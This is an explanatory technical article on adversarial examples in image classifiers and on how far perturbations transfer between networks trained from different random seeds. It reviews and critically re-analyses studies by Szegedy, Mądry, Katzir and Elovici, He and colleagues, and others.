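# Why neural networks that differ only in their initial weights have different adversarial weaknesses

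## Adversarial examples, random initialisation and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, and a change to its pixels too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the effect in neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They noticed that a change computed on one network often fools another, including one trained from different initial weights. Researchers call this transfer.

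However, adversarial examples do not always transfer, even between networks that have the same architecture, data and training recipe and differ only in their random starting weights. Such networks reach almost the same accuracy but share only some of their adversarial weaknesses. This matters to anyone who attacks a network by practising on a separately trained copy, and to anyone who hopes that running several such copies will make attacks harder.

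### Classifiers and their two gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a label. Much of the work on this subject uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network computes one score per class from $x$ and its weights $\theta$. A final operation, softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which users treat as probabilities, and $f(x)$ is the class with the largest number.

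The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved a little while the image stayed fixed. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against this gradient, using small batches of images. An attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel value moved a little while the weights stayed fixed. The attacker moves the image along this gradient. For a CIFAR-10 network, $\nabla_x L$ has 3,072 entries whatever the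 weights are, so one can compare the input gradients of two networks directly.

### Attacks and budgets

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, use the common definition. Given a correctly classified input $x$, a perturbation $\delta$ is adversarial when

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget, and its meaning depends on which norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is Euclidean length, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. An $L_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set it at 8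 for CIFAR-10, about 3% of the colour range of 0 to 255, and at 0.3 for MNIST, a set of grey handwritten digits with values from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain how a change as small as 3% per pixel can change a label. The model's score is the product $w \cdot x$ of a weight vector and the input, so a perturbation $\delta$ adds $w \cdot \delta$ to the score. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the most damaging perturbation moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift grows in proportion to $n$ while the largest change to any pixel stays at $\epsilon$. A perturbation is adversarial mostly because of its direction. If the signs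 were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image.

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same recipe to a network by treating the loss as if it were linear near $x$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

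A real network's loss curves, so one long step can miss. The iterated attack, projected gradient descent, takes several short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues often start the iteration from a random point inside the budget. Both attacks are white-box, since they need the network's weights. Iterating makes the attack much stronger. Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 92.7% to 27.5% under the one-step attack and to 1.2% under seven iterated steps, with the same budget of 8.

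These attacks fix a maximum perturbation size and raise the loss as much as they can within it. The original attack by Szegedy and colleagues instead picks a wrong label $l$ and looks for the smallest perturbation $r$, measured in $L_2$, for which $f(x+r) = l$ and every pixel keeps a legal value. Since the exact problem is hard, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for label $l$, and searched over the weighting. Carlini and Wagner describe the one-step method as "fast, rather than optimal", since it was not designed to find the closest adversarial image.

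Transfer depends on whether an attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works or uses its whole perturbation budget. A network's decision boundary is the surface in input space where its label changes. A minimum-size perturbation stops just past the boundary of the network it was computed on, so a second network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly. An attack that uses its whole budget usually goes well past the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two networks trained on the same 30,000 digits but with layers of different widths. Minimum-size perturbations computed on the narrower network, averaging 0.062 per pixel, caused errors on 26.2% of images in the wider one. Scaling the same perturbations up to 0.1 without changing their direction caused errors on 98%, while random noise of that size caused errors on 2.8%. The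 two networks had different architectures, so they were not retrained copies, but a transfer rate between retrained copies is also nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the attack and its budget.

### What a seed fixes

Training a neural network uses random numbers at several points. Before the first step, they set the initial weights, often drawn from a bell curve centred on zero (initialisation). During training, they determine how the images are shuffled into batches, how they are cropped or mirrored (data augmentation) and, in some networks, which units are switched off at each step (dropout). A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and one seed often controls all of these choices.

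Networks described as having "different seeds" usually differ in more than their initialisation. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks for an ensemble, each network's seed set its weights, dropout masks and batches. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately gave the two networks in each pair different shuffles. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) notes that earlier work on adapting language models generally used one seed for both the new weights and the data order, and then separates the two. Katzir and Elovici isolated initialisation by using one surrogate and 100 further networks that shared the same algorithm, structure and data and differed only in their initial weights.

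Varying several sources of randomness together, rather than initialisation alone, makes little difference to how often networks disagree on ordinary test images. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) gave each source its own seed and varied one at a time, with 100 training runs per condition. Their CIFAR-10 network had 90.0% accuracy. Pairs that differed only in initialisation disagreed on 10.7% of test images, pairs that differed only in data order on 10.6%, and pairs that differed in every source on 10.7%. When every seed was fixed and only rounding differences from a graphics-card library remained, pairs still disagreed on 10.5%.

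Their explanation is that training is unstable. They changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a computer can store, here around $5 \times 10^{-10}$. After three passes through the data, the altered network had 41.27% accuracy and the original had 30.85%, though both finished near 90%. Across many such runs, the one-bit change caused nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined. Because training amplifies any difference, the size of the final disagreement is of little use in identifying its source.

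Other measurements are less consistent. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the one-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts, and lists earlier studies that disagree on whether initialisation or data order matters more. For models that generate images, *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that varying initialisation alone reproduced 67% of the usual seed-to-seed spread in a quality score, varying data order 51%, and varying the random noise used in training 77%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, as one would expect if each source can set off much the same divergence.

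Researchers also do not fully understand why changing the data order and changing the initialisation have similar effects. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) considers the idea that two data orders act like two different datasets during the first steps, but points out that this cannot explain why changing only the initialisation has a similar effect. An experiment that changes both probably gets the size of the difference in adversarial weaknesses between copies about right, but it cannot show that initialisation caused the difference. Even the size is uncertain, because Summers and Dinneen measured unperturbed images and their result may not carry over exactly to adversarial ones.

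### Transfer rates and angles

The source, $f_S$, is the network on which an attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$, and the target, $f_T$, is the network on which the attacker tries it. The perturbed input is $x' = x + \delta$. Katzir and Elovici say that a perturbation transfers in the untargeted sense when both networks change their label, so that $f_S(x') \neq f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x') \neq f_T(x)$. They say that it transfers in the targeted sense when the target changes its label and both networks give the same wrong label, so that $f_T(x') = f_S(x')$. The transfer rate is the share of perturbations that fool the source and also fool the target. The targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate.

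Carlini and Wagner use "targeted" in another sense, for an attack in which the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand, whether or not a second network is involved. Papers also differ in how they report transfer. Mądry and colleagues give the target network's accuracy on transferred images. Lower accuracy means more transfer, but the errors include images the target would have got wrong anyway.

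A rate compares labels, which are all-or-nothing. The angle between two adversarial directions gives a finer measure. If $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the two networks' input gradients at the same image, then

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|\,\|g_T\|} .$$

For a short step of fixed $L_2$ length along $g_S$, the cosine is the rise in the target's loss as a fraction of the rise from an equally long step along the target's own gradient. At 0° the two steps raise the loss equally, and at 90° the step along $g_S$ has no effect to first order.

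To judge a measured angle one needs to know what chance would give, and in high dimensions the answer runs against everyday intuition. BenShmuel derives it in a few lines. Take two independent random directions, as vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one. Rotating the axes changes no angle, so let $a$ point along the first axis. The cosine is then simply $b_1$, the first coordinate of $b$. The squares of all $n$ coordinates of $b$ sum to one, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average of $b_1^2$ is $1/n$. Positive and negative values of $b_1$ are equally likely, which makes its mean zero and its standard deviation

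$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.018 .$$

That is about one degree from perpendicular. BenShmuel also drew 100,000 random pairs of vectors in 3,072 dimensions, and the smallest angle between any pair was 85.29°. The adversarial directions of two untrained networks with random weights are close to 90° apart too.

An angle of 78° is therefore much further from independence than it looks. Its cosine is about 0.2, some eleven standard deviations from the value expected by chance, and a short step taken from one network keeps about a fifth of its effect on the other. That may be enough to fool the second network if the perturbation is large enough. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a direction needs only a positive dot product with the target's gradient and a large enough $\epsilon$.

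Angles between finished perturbations are harder to interpret than angles between gradients. Mądry and colleagues ran the iterated attack on a single network from many random starting points around the same image. The end points had very similar losses, yet the angles between them were close to 90°. Since one network can have many nearly perpendicular adversarial perturbations within the same budget, two perpendicular perturbations from two copies do not prove that the copies differ. To show that they do, one has to compare their gradients or test each perturbation on the other copy.

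### Agreement on ordinary images

Retrained copies of a network are very hard to tell apart by their accuracy on unperturbed images. Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times with the same recipe. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and that small spread was mostly luck with the particular test images. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02% better than average on the other half.

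The copies differ on individual images. They classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%, but such images are a minority. Jordan cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as either one errs, which would mean that two copies agree here on roughly 94 images in 100.

Models that agree in this way can still disagree on other kinds of input. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared models that differed only in initialisation or only in data order, and found that neither difference affected accuracy on inputs like the training data. On inputs from outside that distribution, accuracy changed by at least 10% in a plurality of cases and by more than 90% in the most extreme one. Disagreement on adversarial images is even harder to explain, because each image differs by only a few brightness levels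 from a picture that both models label correctly.

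## How often retrained copies are fooled by the same perturbation

Reported transfer rates between retrained copies range from under 5% to almost 100%. Most of this variation comes from the choice of attack. A perturbation that stops at the decision boundary of the copy it was made for rarely fools another copy, while one that goes well past the boundary usually does. Researchers who used different attacks have therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether a network's initial weights matter.

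### Early evidence

Szegedy and colleagues claimed that many adversarial examples still fool a network retrained from different initial weights, but no pair of networks in their tables differs in initial weights alone. The two closest networks had the same layers but were trained on different halves of the MNIST training digits.

Minimum-size perturbations computed on network A caused errors on 5.9% of test images in network B, and those computed on B caused errors on 8.2% in A. Random noise of a similar size caused errors on about 2.3%, barely above the networks' error rate on clean images.

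When Szegedy and colleagues scaled the perturbations up to 0.1 per pixel, the rates rose to 43% from A to B and 27% from B to A. With the smaller perturbations, the rate from B to A had been the higher of the two. These figures all probably understate transfer between networks that differ only in their initial weights, because A and B were trained on different digits. At the larger size, perturbations made for either A or a wider network trained on the same digits as A fooled the other network 96% to 98% of the time.

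In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained several networks that had the same architecture, training process and test accuracy but different initial weights. They ran the same iterated attack on each network and plotted where the adversarial images lay relative to the original. The points were widely scattered, and they concluded that each model has "its own vulnerable spots". They used this finding to motivate a defence that switches at random between sets of weights.

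The plot is weak evidence for this because it covers only two randomly chosen pixel values, out of 784 for an MNIST digit or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and comes with no statistic. Suppose the perturbations from two copies move every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget, and move 60% of the values in the same direction. Their cosine is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is far above chance. But on two randomly chosen values, they would agree on both 36% of the time, compared with 25% for unrelated perturbations, and that difference would not be visible in a plot with a handful of points.

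The plot also has no control. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated attacks on a single network end at nearly perpendicular perturbations, so one network would produce a scatter too. We cannot tell from the positions of the points whether one copy's perturbation would fool another.

### Perturbations that stop at the boundary

Katzir and Elovici trained a convolutional network on MNIST as the source, chose 1,000 test digits and computed 100 perturbations for each. They then tested all 100,000 perturbations on 100 retrained copies of the network. Their attack, a white-box version of HopSkipJump, finds many perturbations for one image by moving along the source's decision boundary, so the perturbed images all lie very close to that boundary.

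On average, a perturbation fooled 8% of the copies, and it produced the same wrong label as on the source in only 2%. The rates were higher on CIFAR-10, where Katzir and Elovici used a deeper network, VGG19, and 100 perturbations for each of 100 photographs. In that experiment, a perturbation fooled an average of 36% of the copies and produced the same wrong label in 23%. Perturbations that fooled every copy were extremely rare in both experiments.

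The choice of image mattered more than the choice of perturbation. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the untargeted rate was 0.02 among perturbations of the same digit and 0.18 across all perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the two figures were 0.19 and 0.45.

Taken at face value, a standard deviation of 0.45 is close to the maximum. Rates between 0 and 1 that average 0.36 cannot have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64} = 0.48$, and they reach it only if every perturbation fools either all the copies or none. Most of the CIFAR-10 perturbations must therefore have fooled either a large majority of the 100 copies or hardly any, which fits poorly with Katzir and Elovici's conclusion that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given perturbation will transfer.

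Katzir and Elovici got better evidence that transfer is unpredictable by changing the source network. They trained two VGG19 sources that differed only in their initial weights, computed 10,000 perturbations on each with matching attack settings, and tried both sets on 100 further copies. The two sources gave the same outcome in 80% of cases for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted. But many perturbations fooled none of the copies, whichever source they came from. When Katzir and Elovici excluded these, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted.

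The drop is so large because both sources failed in most of the cases where they originally agreed. All the disagreements remain after the exclusion, so if 20% of all outcomes differ and 73% of the retained ones differ, the retained outcomes make up 0.20/0.73, or about 27%, of the total. The average untargeted rate of the two sources was therefore at most about 17%, compared with 36% in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment. The new random draw of photographs may explain part of the gap. At a rate of 17%, two unrelated sources would still agree in just over 70% of cases because both would usually fail, so 80% agreement is little evidence that the sources are alike.

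Katzir and Elovici attribute the disagreement entirely to the sources' initial weights. Supporting this would also require comparing two sets of perturbations from the same source. Even perturbations of a single CIFAR-10 image varied in how many copies they fooled, so some of the disagreement may have other causes.

A perturbation can fool a different kind of model more often than it fools a retrained copy. Katzir and Elovici tested perturbations from their MNIST network on 100 random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. The average untargeted transfer rate was 74%, compared with 8% for the retrained copies. Transfer depends on how easily the target's output changes and how closely the target resembles the source.

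### Perturbations that use a full budget

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) found far higher rates and concluded that initialisation has no significant effect on transfer. They trained ten copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. They tested perturbations made on each copy against the other nine, which gave 90 source-target pairs. The attack was projected gradient descent with 40 steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and they counted only images that both networks had classified correctly.

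The attack produced 9,085 ± 12 adversarial images per pair (mean ± standard deviation across pairs), of which 8,166 ± 104 also fooled the target, a transfer rate of 89.9%. Because the results varied little between pairs of seeds, Ravikumar and colleagues judged initialisation unimportant. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered much more. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam raised the rate for ResNet18 to 98.2% and lowered it for a version of VGG11 from 83.0% to 49.1%.

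A steady count shows that an attacker can expect roughly the same number of successes whichever seeds the source and target have. It does not show that the same images transfer each time. Suppose that every image transferred by luck, with an independent 90% chance for each pair. The count would then have a standard deviation of only

$$\sqrt{9085 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 29 .$$

So the count would vary very little between pairs even if a different tenth of the images failed for every pair. The measured value of 104 is larger than 29, so perturbations transfer slightly better between some pairs of seeds than others.

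The gap between the source and the target is a better measure of what retraining changes. If retraining changed nothing, every perturbation that fooled the source would also fool the target. With projected gradient descent the transfer rate falls about 10 percentage points short of that. With attacks that look for the nearest decision boundary, it falls about 95 points short on the same ResNet18 networks:

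| Attack | Average $L_2$ length of perturbation | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, no confidence margin | 0.178 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary | 0.413 | 5.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, large confidence margin | 0.991 | 82.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, budget 8/255 | 1.409 | 89.9% |

With a confidence margin, the attack continues past the boundary until the wrong label leads by a set amount.

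These figures largely resolve the conflict with Katzir and Elovici, whose perturbations also stopped at the boundary. Their 36% on CIFAR-10 is still well above the 4% to 6% in the table. One likely reason is that they computed 100 perturbations per image, most of which cannot have been the smallest possible. They also used a different network and training recipe.

A linear approximation shows why extra length helps so much. Suppose that the source and the target each have a boundary at distance $r$ along their own gradient, and that the angle between the two gradients is $\varphi$. A step along the source's gradient crosses the source's boundary after a distance $r$, but it crosses the target's boundary only after

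$$r_T = \frac{r}{\cos\varphi} .$$

At 78° the cosine is about 0.2, so the perturbation has to be five times as long to fool both networks as to fool one. In the experiments of Ravikumar and colleagues, the perturbations from projected gradient descent were about eight times as long as the smallest ones. In this simple model, perturbations of that length would fool both networks at any angle up to about 83°. Real boundaries curve, and an $L_\infty$ attack follows the signs of the gradient rather than the gradient itself, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it shows how two copies can have very different adversarial directions and still fail on mostly the same perturbed images.

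How often a perturbation transfers seems to depend on how far past the source network's boundary it goes, not just on its length. On the ResNet18 networks trained with Adam, DeepFool's perturbations had an average length of 0.283, and 3.7% of them transferred. Carlini and Wagner's attack with a large margin produced slightly shorter perturbations, averaging 0.265, and 25.1% of them transferred.

The number of perturbations that transfer can therefore be stable across seeds even if different ones transfer each time. Katzir and Elovici's comparison of two sources is evidence of such a change, but only near the boundary. Much less change is possible at a full budget. If two sources each fail on about 10% of images, their outcomes can differ on at most about 20%.

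### Network size and adversarial training

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues measured transfer between CIFAR-10 networks with independent initial weights, again with a budget of 8. They expected copies with the same architecture and training method to be the worst case for a defender. They tested a simple network and a wider one, each with and without adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the images as the network trains on them. They concluded that transfer falls as networks get larger and as the attack used in training gets stronger.

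The reported accuracies do not support the conclusion about size for ordinarily trained networks. Under the seven-step attack, perturbations from a copy reduced the simple network's accuracy to 6.6% and the wide network's to 0.0%. Under the one-step attack, they reduced accuracy to 32.9% and 21.3%. Transfer rose with width in both cases. The 0.0% is odd because the wide network kept 4.1% accuracy when the attacker used that network's own gradients, so the white-box attack was probably not finding the most damaging perturbations.

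Among adversarially trained copies, the target's accuracy under the transferred attack rose with width, from 57.7% to 64.2%. But the wide network was also more accurate on clean images, at 87.3% against 79.4%. The attack lowered accuracy by 21.7 percentage points in the simple network and 23.1 in the wide one, which is 27% and 26% of their clean accuracy, so width made almost no difference by this measure. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found a mild fall in transfer when they enlarged an ordinarily trained network, so the evidence on size is mixed.

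Adversarial training has a much larger effect, raising the simple network's accuracy under transferred attacks from 6.6% to 57.7%. Most of this improvement comes from the targets being harder to fool with any attack. Perturbations made on a copy of the simple network did 94% as much damage as a white-box attack without adversarial training, and still did 67% as much with it. Adversarial training also seems to leave the copies with less in common, since on MNIST, training against the one-step attack made the gradients of two copies considerably less correlated.

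In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that adversarially trained networks produce perturbations that transfer better. They computed perturbations on small versions of four architectures and tested them on larger networks from eight architectures. Both groups included networks trained with and without adversarial training. They used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and a budget of 16. Their attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, which helps perturbations transfer between architectures.

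The two sets of results are easier to compare side by side. The figures are the target's accuracy, so lower numbers mean more damage.

| Source and target | Mądry and colleagues, simple CIFAR-10 network | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source, ordinary target | 6.6% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained source, ordinary target | 71.8% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary source, adversarially trained target | 78.1% | 48.1% |
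| Adversarially trained source, adversarially trained target | 57.7% | 13.2% |

The two conclusions come from different comparisons. Mądry and colleagues changed the training of the source and the target together, and found that perturbations transfer less between adversarially trained pairs than between ordinary pairs. Awad and colleagues compared how much damage different sources do to the same target. In both sets of results, an adversarially trained source does far more damage than an ordinary one when the target is adversarially trained.

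Against ordinary targets, Mądry and colleagues found an ordinary source far more damaging than the alternative, while Awad and colleagues found it slightly less damaging. A likely reason is that Mądry and colleagues' ordinary source was a retrained copy of the target, which gave it a large advantage. Awad and colleagues used sources and targets that differed in design or size, so none of their ordinary sources had that advantage, and their results provide little evidence about retrained copies. The two studies also used different datasets, attacks and budgets.

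### Perturbations designed to separate copies

An attacker with full access to several copies can also choose which of them to fool. In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) trained five MNIST networks that differed only in their initial weights, then attacked four of them using 25 images of the digit 0. For each image and each of the 15 possible groups of one to four networks, they looked for a perturbation that would make every network in the group classify the image as 9 while the rest of the four still classified it as 0. Both of their attack methods succeeded in every case.

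The attacks minimise a sum with one term per network:

$$J(x) = \sum_{i} \| p_i(x) - e_i \|^2 .$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from network $i$, and $e_i$ is a list with a one at the label that the attacker wants from that network and zeros elsewhere. Each step changes the image to bring all the networks' outputs closer to their assigned labels at once.

An attacker could fool one network without fooling another even if the two were very similar, so Khan and colleagues went too far in concluding that equivalent networks do not "think alike" at all. The attacker can take one network's gradient and remove the part that lies along the other's. To first order, a step in the remaining direction has no effect on the second network. On the first, it has a share $\sin\varphi$ of the effect of an equal step along the full gradient, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two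 gradients. Even when the cosine of that angle is 0.9, the share is 44%. The experiment proves that perturbations specific to some copies exist close to ordinary images, but it does not measure how often an ordinary attack finds them.

Other results in the same experiment suggest that the copies share some weaknesses. On average, perturbations that fooled more of the four networks were smaller, which surprised Khan and colleagues. They suspected that their attacks had not found the smallest possible perturbations. But shared adversarial directions could also explain the result, since a perturbation that fools only one of the four networks has to avoid those directions. A fifth network, which was not used in the attack, also lost more confidence in the correct label as the number of fooled networks rose.

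## Splitting a perturbation into a shared and a seed-specific part

Khan and colleagues searched for perturbations that fool some copies and spare others. Perturbations from an ordinary attack on one copy also work better on that copy than on the rest, even though the attack doesn't try to spare the others. One explanation is that each perturbation is the sum of a shared component, which works on every retrained copy, and a seed-specific component, which works on only one. He, Lou and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Example Decomposition* by separating the two components and trying each on its own.

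They took the idea from *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which split the input gradient of a single network. Wu and colleagues averaged the gradient over many noisy versions of an image, then took the part of the original gradient perpendicular to that average. For the image they plotted, a small step in either direction changed the label given by the source network, a ResNet34. On DenseNet121, which has a different architecture, a small step along the average changed the label, but even a large step along the perpendicular part did not. Averaging over noisy images removes the part of one network's gradient that varies quickly between nearby inputs. Testing whether that part also varies between seeds requires retrained copies of the network.

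### Subtracting the shared direction

He and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plus five more for testing. For each image, they separated the components in three steps:

1. They attacked one copy, the source, which gave a perturbation $\delta$.
2. They averaged the outputs of the other nine copies and attacked the average as if it were a single network, which gave a perturbation $m$.
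3. They projected $\delta$ onto $m$ and subtracted the projection, which left a remainder $q$:

$$q = \delta - \frac{\delta \cdot m}{\|m\|^2}\, m .$$

The perturbation $m$ has to raise the loss of nine copies at once, so it cannot depend much on the peculiarities of any one copy. If the copies' seed-specific components point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel in the average. He and colleagues therefore treat $m$ as the shared direction and $q$ as the seed-specific component.

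The attack took ten sign-gradient steps on each of the first 2,000 test images. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 4 of 255 brightness levels and half the limit that Ravikumar and colleagues used. The table gives fooling rates, meaning the share of images whose predicted label the perturbation changed.

| Network | Perturbation | Source | Nine averaged copies | Unseen copies |
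|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Whole, $\delta$ | 68.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| ResNet18 | Shared, $m$ | 63.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| ResNet18 | Remainder, $q$ | 60.2% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| DenseNet121 | Whole, $\delta$ | 70.0% | 47.1% | 49.8% |
| DenseNet121 | Shared, $m$ | 64.3% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| DenseNet121 | Remainder, $q$ | 64.9% | 27.1% | 29.6% |

On ResNet18, the remainder was almost as effective as the whole perturbation against the source but less than half as effective against unseen copies. The shared perturbation worked about equally well on all of them. DenseNet121 showed the same pattern, though its remainder transferred somewhat more.

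These fooling rates count every image, so they are not transfer rates, which count only the images on which the source fails. The whole perturbation fooled the ResNet18 source on 68.3% of images and unseen copies on 46.7%, so its transfer rate was at most 68%. The figures for $m$ describe a separate attack with the full budget, not the much shorter piece that He and colleagues subtracted from $\delta$.

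He and colleagues did not report a control measurement of how often a random perturbation of the same size changes a label, so some of the 20.3% may have nothing to do with the source. They also trained every network for only ten passes through the data to save computing time, and fully trained copies could share more or less than these did.

He and colleagues then mixed the two directions in other proportions, stretching each mixture until every pixel moved by the full budget. The original perturbation, stretched in the same way, fooled the source on 69.8% of images and unseen copies on 51.0%. A mixture with equal amounts of $q$ and $m$ fooled the source equally often and unseen copies on 56.4% of images. With twice as much $m$ as $q$, the rates were 68.5% for the source and 65.2% for unseen copies. An ordinary attack therefore puts far more of its budget into the seed-specific component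 than is necessary to fool even the source.

### How much of a perturbation is shared

He and colleagues reported the proportions of the original mixture. If $\hat q$ and $\hat m$ are vectors of length one along $q$ and $m$, then on ResNet18

$$\delta \approx 1.319\,\hat q + 0.386\,\hat m .$$

The two directions are perpendicular, so the squared length of $\delta$ is $1.319^2 + 0.386^2 \approx 1.889$, and its length is about 1.374. This is a plausible value, since a perturbation that moved all 3,072 values by the full 0.03 would have length 1.66. The part along the estimated shared direction makes up

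$$\frac{0.386^2}{1.889} \approx 0.079$$

of the squared length, or about 8%. The cosine between $\delta$ and $m$ is $0.386/1.374 \approx 0.281$, which corresponds to an angle of about 74°. That is some fifteen standard deviations from what chance would give for two random directions.

Subtracting the shared part from the perturbation cut the fooling rate on unseen copies from 46.7% to 20.3%. The subtraction shortened the perturbation by only 4%, so the change in size cannot explain the drop.

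The figure of 8% is probably too low, because nine copies are too few for their seed-specific components to cancel completely. A simple model can correct for this. It is only an illustration and does not come from He and colleagues. Suppose that the adversarial direction of copy $i$ at a given image is

$$d_i = s + r_i ,$$

where $s$ is the same for every copy and the $r_i$ are independent of one another, with an average of zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the $r_i$ will be nearly perpendicular to $s$ and to each other. Give every $d_i$ length one, and let $\rho = \|s\|^2$ be the shared fraction of its squared length. The rest, $1-\rho$, belongs to $r_i$.

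The only thing that two copies have in common is $s$, so the cosine between their directions is $d_i \cdot d_j = \rho$. The average of $n$ other copies is $s$ plus the average of their $r_j$, and has squared length $\rho + (1-\rho)/n$. Its dot product with the direction of the copy under attack is again $\rho$, so the cosine between the two is

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}} .$$

Setting this equal to 0.281 with $n = 9$ gives $\rho \approx 0.135$. By this estimate, about 13.5% of a perturbation's squared length is shared, and the perturbations of two copies are about 82° apart. In the linear approximation from the previous section, a perturbation would have to be about seven times as long to fool both copies as to fool one. Ravikumar and colleagues' full-budget perturbations, on networks trained differently, were slightly longer than that.

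### Testing the model against the ablations

In this model, 42% of the squared length of the nine-copy average still comes from the copies' own $r_j$, so using more copies should improve the estimate of the shared direction. The cosine between the average and the direction of an unseen copy should rise from 0.18 with two copies to 0.28 with nine, and level off at $\sqrt{\rho} \approx 0.37$. The results of He and colleagues change in the predicted direction. With three copies, $m$ fooled unseen copies on 51.9% of images and $q$ on 29.2%. With five copies the rates were 55.2% and 24.6%, and in the main experiment they were 59.5% and 20.3%.

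The remainder $q$ also still contains some of the shared direction, because the estimate of that direction is imperfect. In the model, subtracting the projection onto a nine-copy average removes only 58% of $s$ from the source's perturbation, which leaves $q$ with a cosine of about 0.06 with the direction of an unseen copy. This could explain part of the remaining transfer, but probably not most of it, because $q$ also fooled the nine copies used to compute $m$. To first order, it should have no average effect on them, but it fooled them on 19.8% of images, almost as often as it fooled unseen copies. Curvature in the loss may account for the rest, or random perturbations may also fool the networks, which was not tested.

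If some of $s$ remains after subtracting the projection, subtracting a larger multiple of it should separate the components better. He and colleagues tried multiples from 0.1 to 2. The gap between the fooling rates on the source and on the nine copies was largest, 40.6 percentage points, at a multiple of 1.2. But it was 38.3 points at 0.8 and 36.1 at 1.0, so the curve has no clear peak. A multiple of 1.0 should reproduce the main experiment, but the fooling rate on the source was 52.7% instead of 60.2%. Because a difference that large is unexplained, the best multiple is uncertain.

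The number of attack steps hardly mattered. With five steps the remainder fooled the nine copies on 20.6% of images, and with 100 steps on 18.7%. The budget mattered a great deal:

| Budget, in brightness levels out of 255 | Whole, on source | Whole, on unseen copies | Remainder, on source | Remainder, on unseen copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 39.0% | about 15% | 26.6% | about 6% |
| 3.8 | 68.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% | 20.3% |
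| 7.7 | 81.2% | 73.6% | 77.7% | 40.0% |

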